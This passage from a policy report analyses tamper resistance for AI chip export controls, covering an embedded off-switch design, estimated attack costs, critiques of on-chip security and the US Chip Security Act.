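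Ansari's target for both groups is that circumvention should cost more than compliance, which is different from a target based on the attacker's gain. Suppose a company can get a licence for $500 per chip in fees and paperwork. A lock that costs $600 per chip to break would give it a reason to comply. The same lock would do little to deter a smuggler who can't get a licence at any price, because complying would mean going without the chip. A lock could therefore be good enough for domestic regulation but far too weak for export control.

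For states, Ansari's model is the monitoring of nuclear materials. Inspectors might find evidence of tampering by examining chips, cutting through a sample of them, or finding inconsistencies in the chip registry. Cutting through a chip destroys it, so testing 200 accelerators this way at $30,000 each would cost $6 million in hardware.

A regulator can test whether tampering is detectable more easily than it can test how much tampering costs. A red team could alter 20 chips, mix them with 20 untouched ones, and ask inspectors to pick out the altered chips. If the inspectors found all 20, the regulator could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of chips altered by the same attack, but the result wouldn't apply to other attacks.

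O'Gara and colleagues also call for defences against well-resourced attackers, "potentially up to and including state-level actors", but they list this as an open challenge and don't set a measurable target.

### How the embedded off-switch works

Unlike the enclosure, Petrie's design makes the attacker defeat thousands of small locks inside the chip. Each lock is a dead man's switch that stops the chip when permission runs out. Petrie chose this approach because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location.

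A security block has four main parts:

- A random-number generator, which can take as few as 70 transistors.
- A circuit that checks the authority's signature, with about 9,000 logic gates.
- A counter that holds the usage allowance.
- A small piece of logic that the chip needs in order to work, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of its address.

At about four transistors per gate, a block has fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, hence the 0.5% figure. Petrie would put the security circuits right beside the logic they control, so an attacker who tries to cut one risks damaging the other.

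The random number, or nonce, stops the owner from reusing an old licence, because each licence is valid only for the number that the block has just generated. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day for five years, the authority would issue about 36 trillion licences. With a 128-bit nonce, the chance of a new one matching any earlier one would still be only about 1 in 10^25.

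The owner has to send these numbers out of the data centre, which may worry operators who keep their chips off the internet. Petrie puts the output at around 10 kilobytes, but each number takes 16 bytes, so 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. That is still small, but it is enough to hide some stolen data.

#### The billion-dollar attacker

Petrie mainly considers a non-state group that has hardware expertise and wants to unlock chips in secret, such as a clandestine $1 billion project. Petrie includes a state that attacks openly only as the "ambitious" case. RAND's highest attacker tier also has a $1 billion budget, but RAND reserves that tier for the most capable states.

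A $1 billion project covering 10,000 chips would cost $100,000 per chip, so it would make sense only if V were higher than that. The highest Chinese prices of late 2026 put V at up to $350,000, so the project could make sense for a buyer facing those prices. If it covered 100,000 chips, it would cost $10,000 per chip, which many more buyers would find worthwhile.

A regulator could turn Petrie's scenario into a requirement that unlocking 10,000 chips must cost more than $1 billion, which would be more precise than any of the other targets. Petrie doesn't state this requirement himself.

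#### What nobody has measured

Petrie's paper analyzes a design but doesn't report a prototype or any attack tests. Its result could depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured.

The cost of an attack depends heavily on the risk of ruining the chip with each physical alteration. In the earlier example, with about 5,000 alterations per chip, a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin each time brought the hardware cost to $4.5 million per working chip, which is far too expensive. If the chance were one in ten thousand, about 61% of the chips would survive, the hardware cost would fall to $49,000 per working chip, and the same lock might be worth attacking.

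Petrie argues that a fault injection attack would have to fool thousands of separate circuit blocks, and that such attacks are unreliable even against one. But having many blocks helps much less if successes accumulate over repeated attempts. For example, if each injected fault fooled a random 1.4% of the blocks, and fooled blocks kept their allowance, half of the blocks would be running after about 50 faults. Petrie proposes random timing for the checks and detectors that reset the allowance when they sense an attack. This defense would depend heavily on the detectors, and Raspberry Pi found that it had overestimated the ones on its own chip.

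The random-number generator also needs protection, because an attacker who made its output predictable might be able to reuse old licences. Petrie proposes combining several sources of randomness. As a backup, some blocks could count licences instead, by permanently setting one antifuse per licence. About 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licences for five years. But setting them takes a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to cut off.

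Another backup uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must contain the 50 bits the block requests. After five years, the licences could have revealed half the secret bits. Petrie calculates that guessing the 25 missing bits in a typical request would take about a year at one guess per second.

That estimate looks too high. Some requests will include fewer bits that the attacker doesn't know, and those are much easier to guess. If each failed guess led to a new request, every bit would have a 75% chance of being right, because the attacker knows half of them and would guess half of the rest correctly. The chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75^50, or about one in 1.8 million. At two seconds per attempt, success would take about six weeks on average. This wouldn't unlock a chip that also had other kinds of block, and nobody has tested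 the original estimate on hardware.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defences against side-channel attacks, which are a concern mainly for the variants that store secrets, and against faults, which are a concern for every variant. The blocks could be bigger, because even at three times the size they would take up only about 1.5% of the chip.

Some weaknesses lie outside the chip. If an enemy destroyed every copy of the authority's private key, all the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each is another target for thieves. A mistake in the blocks could also shut down chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

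A test chip with a few hundred blocks would probably be enough to measure how often alterations ruin a chip, whether faults add up, and how the random-number generators behave under attack. It wouldn't show whether an attacker could find a route around the blocks in a full accelerator.

### Will owners get around on-chip mechanisms anyway?

Baker and colleagues are sceptical of any verification that relies on security features inside AI chips. They argue that without a major effort by defenders, these features will probably have unfixable flaws that let chip owners bypass them. That effort could include replacing millions of insecure chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

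Baker and colleagues base part of their case on the industry's record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware roots of trust, the components that a chip's other security checks depend on. Baker and colleagues also found that chipmakers rarely ask leading academic laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia had no bug bounty programme, and companies with one rarely offered more than $100,000 for a hardware flaw.

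The other part concerns problems that are hard to avoid in any fast chip. Security can reduce performance or delay a release, and one expert said it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to accept these drawbacks. Flaws that can't be fixed and a rival country's role in manufacturing also make chips harder to secure.

Baker and colleagues qualify the argument, saying that existing mechanisms might prove secure enough and that the necessary effort may be feasible over a longer period. They also mention the iPhone, which hobbyists often unlocked in the early and mid-2010s. Publicly known methods now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated the software for several years. This trend is encouraging, although owners of governed chips may refuse updates.

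The proposals address some of these points. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on some of its on-chip processors, so at least part of the industry takes more care than the list of past failures suggests. Petrie's blocks may be less prone to flaws because they are small and always do the same job. Baker and colleagues think flaws are especially likely in mechanisms that are complex or have to change.

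Baker and colleagues prefer to put some of the verification in separate devices. Network taps could record the data that passes between chips, and sensors could measure power use. Engineers could design these devices for security from the start, add them to existing chips and replace them if they failed. Baker and colleagues include the sealed enclosure with a monitoring processor in this group, so they aren't rejecting that design. However, sensors are less precise than a meter inside the chip, and close monitoring might take millions of them.

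The objection is strongest against the first stage of CNAS's plan, which would add a licence to chips that were never designed to resist tampering by their owners. It is weaker against the off-switch and the enclosure, which are efforts of the kind that Baker and colleagues say is missing. Neither has been tested against attacks, so nobody knows whether either would succeed.

### What Congress and the industry ask for

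The Chip Security Act's central requirement, in the March 2026 version that Rehman quotes, is a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". That passage doesn't set a level of tamper resistance, such as a minimum attack cost, a minimum time to break or a required certificate.

The mechanism only has to be reliable "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. This standard probably rules out off-switches and governance-grade meters for now, since neither has a working prototype. It also makes it hard to show that a mechanism has failed. If an owner defeated a location check for $100, the Commerce Department could still argue that nothing better had been practicable.

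The mechanism may not involve the chip. According to Newsroom America, the options include facility inspections, company statements about where their chips are, and location pings. An owner can defeat a company statement just by lying, so the deterrent is the chance of getting caught and the penalty, not c. Rehman points out that one option is enough and that the Commerce Department would choose it.

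She also objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so owners would have time to move incriminating equipment. That would weaken the tamper-evident designs in particular.

The future of the Chip Security Act was still undecided in early December 2026. The House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The act was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might include, and Rehman expected the final text in December. Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for the defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

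Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association have addressed whether chipmakers can build the tracking at all, rather than how well it would resist tampering. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia never put its private assurance to Representative Foster in writing, and it didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation. The association's complaint that the mandates are untested is fair when applied to resistance to attack, but testing would be a better response than dropping the idea.

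CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses location verification methods by viability, cost-effectiveness, implementation requirements, and value for enforcement. None of these criteria is a minimum level of tamper resistance, though cost-effectiveness partly depends on how tamper-resistant a method is. Ansari cites an estimate that a software-based system with several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. To judge whether that is good value, a regulator would also need to know how much the system adds to a smuggler's costs, which the CSET researcher in Tavenner's interview called unknowable.
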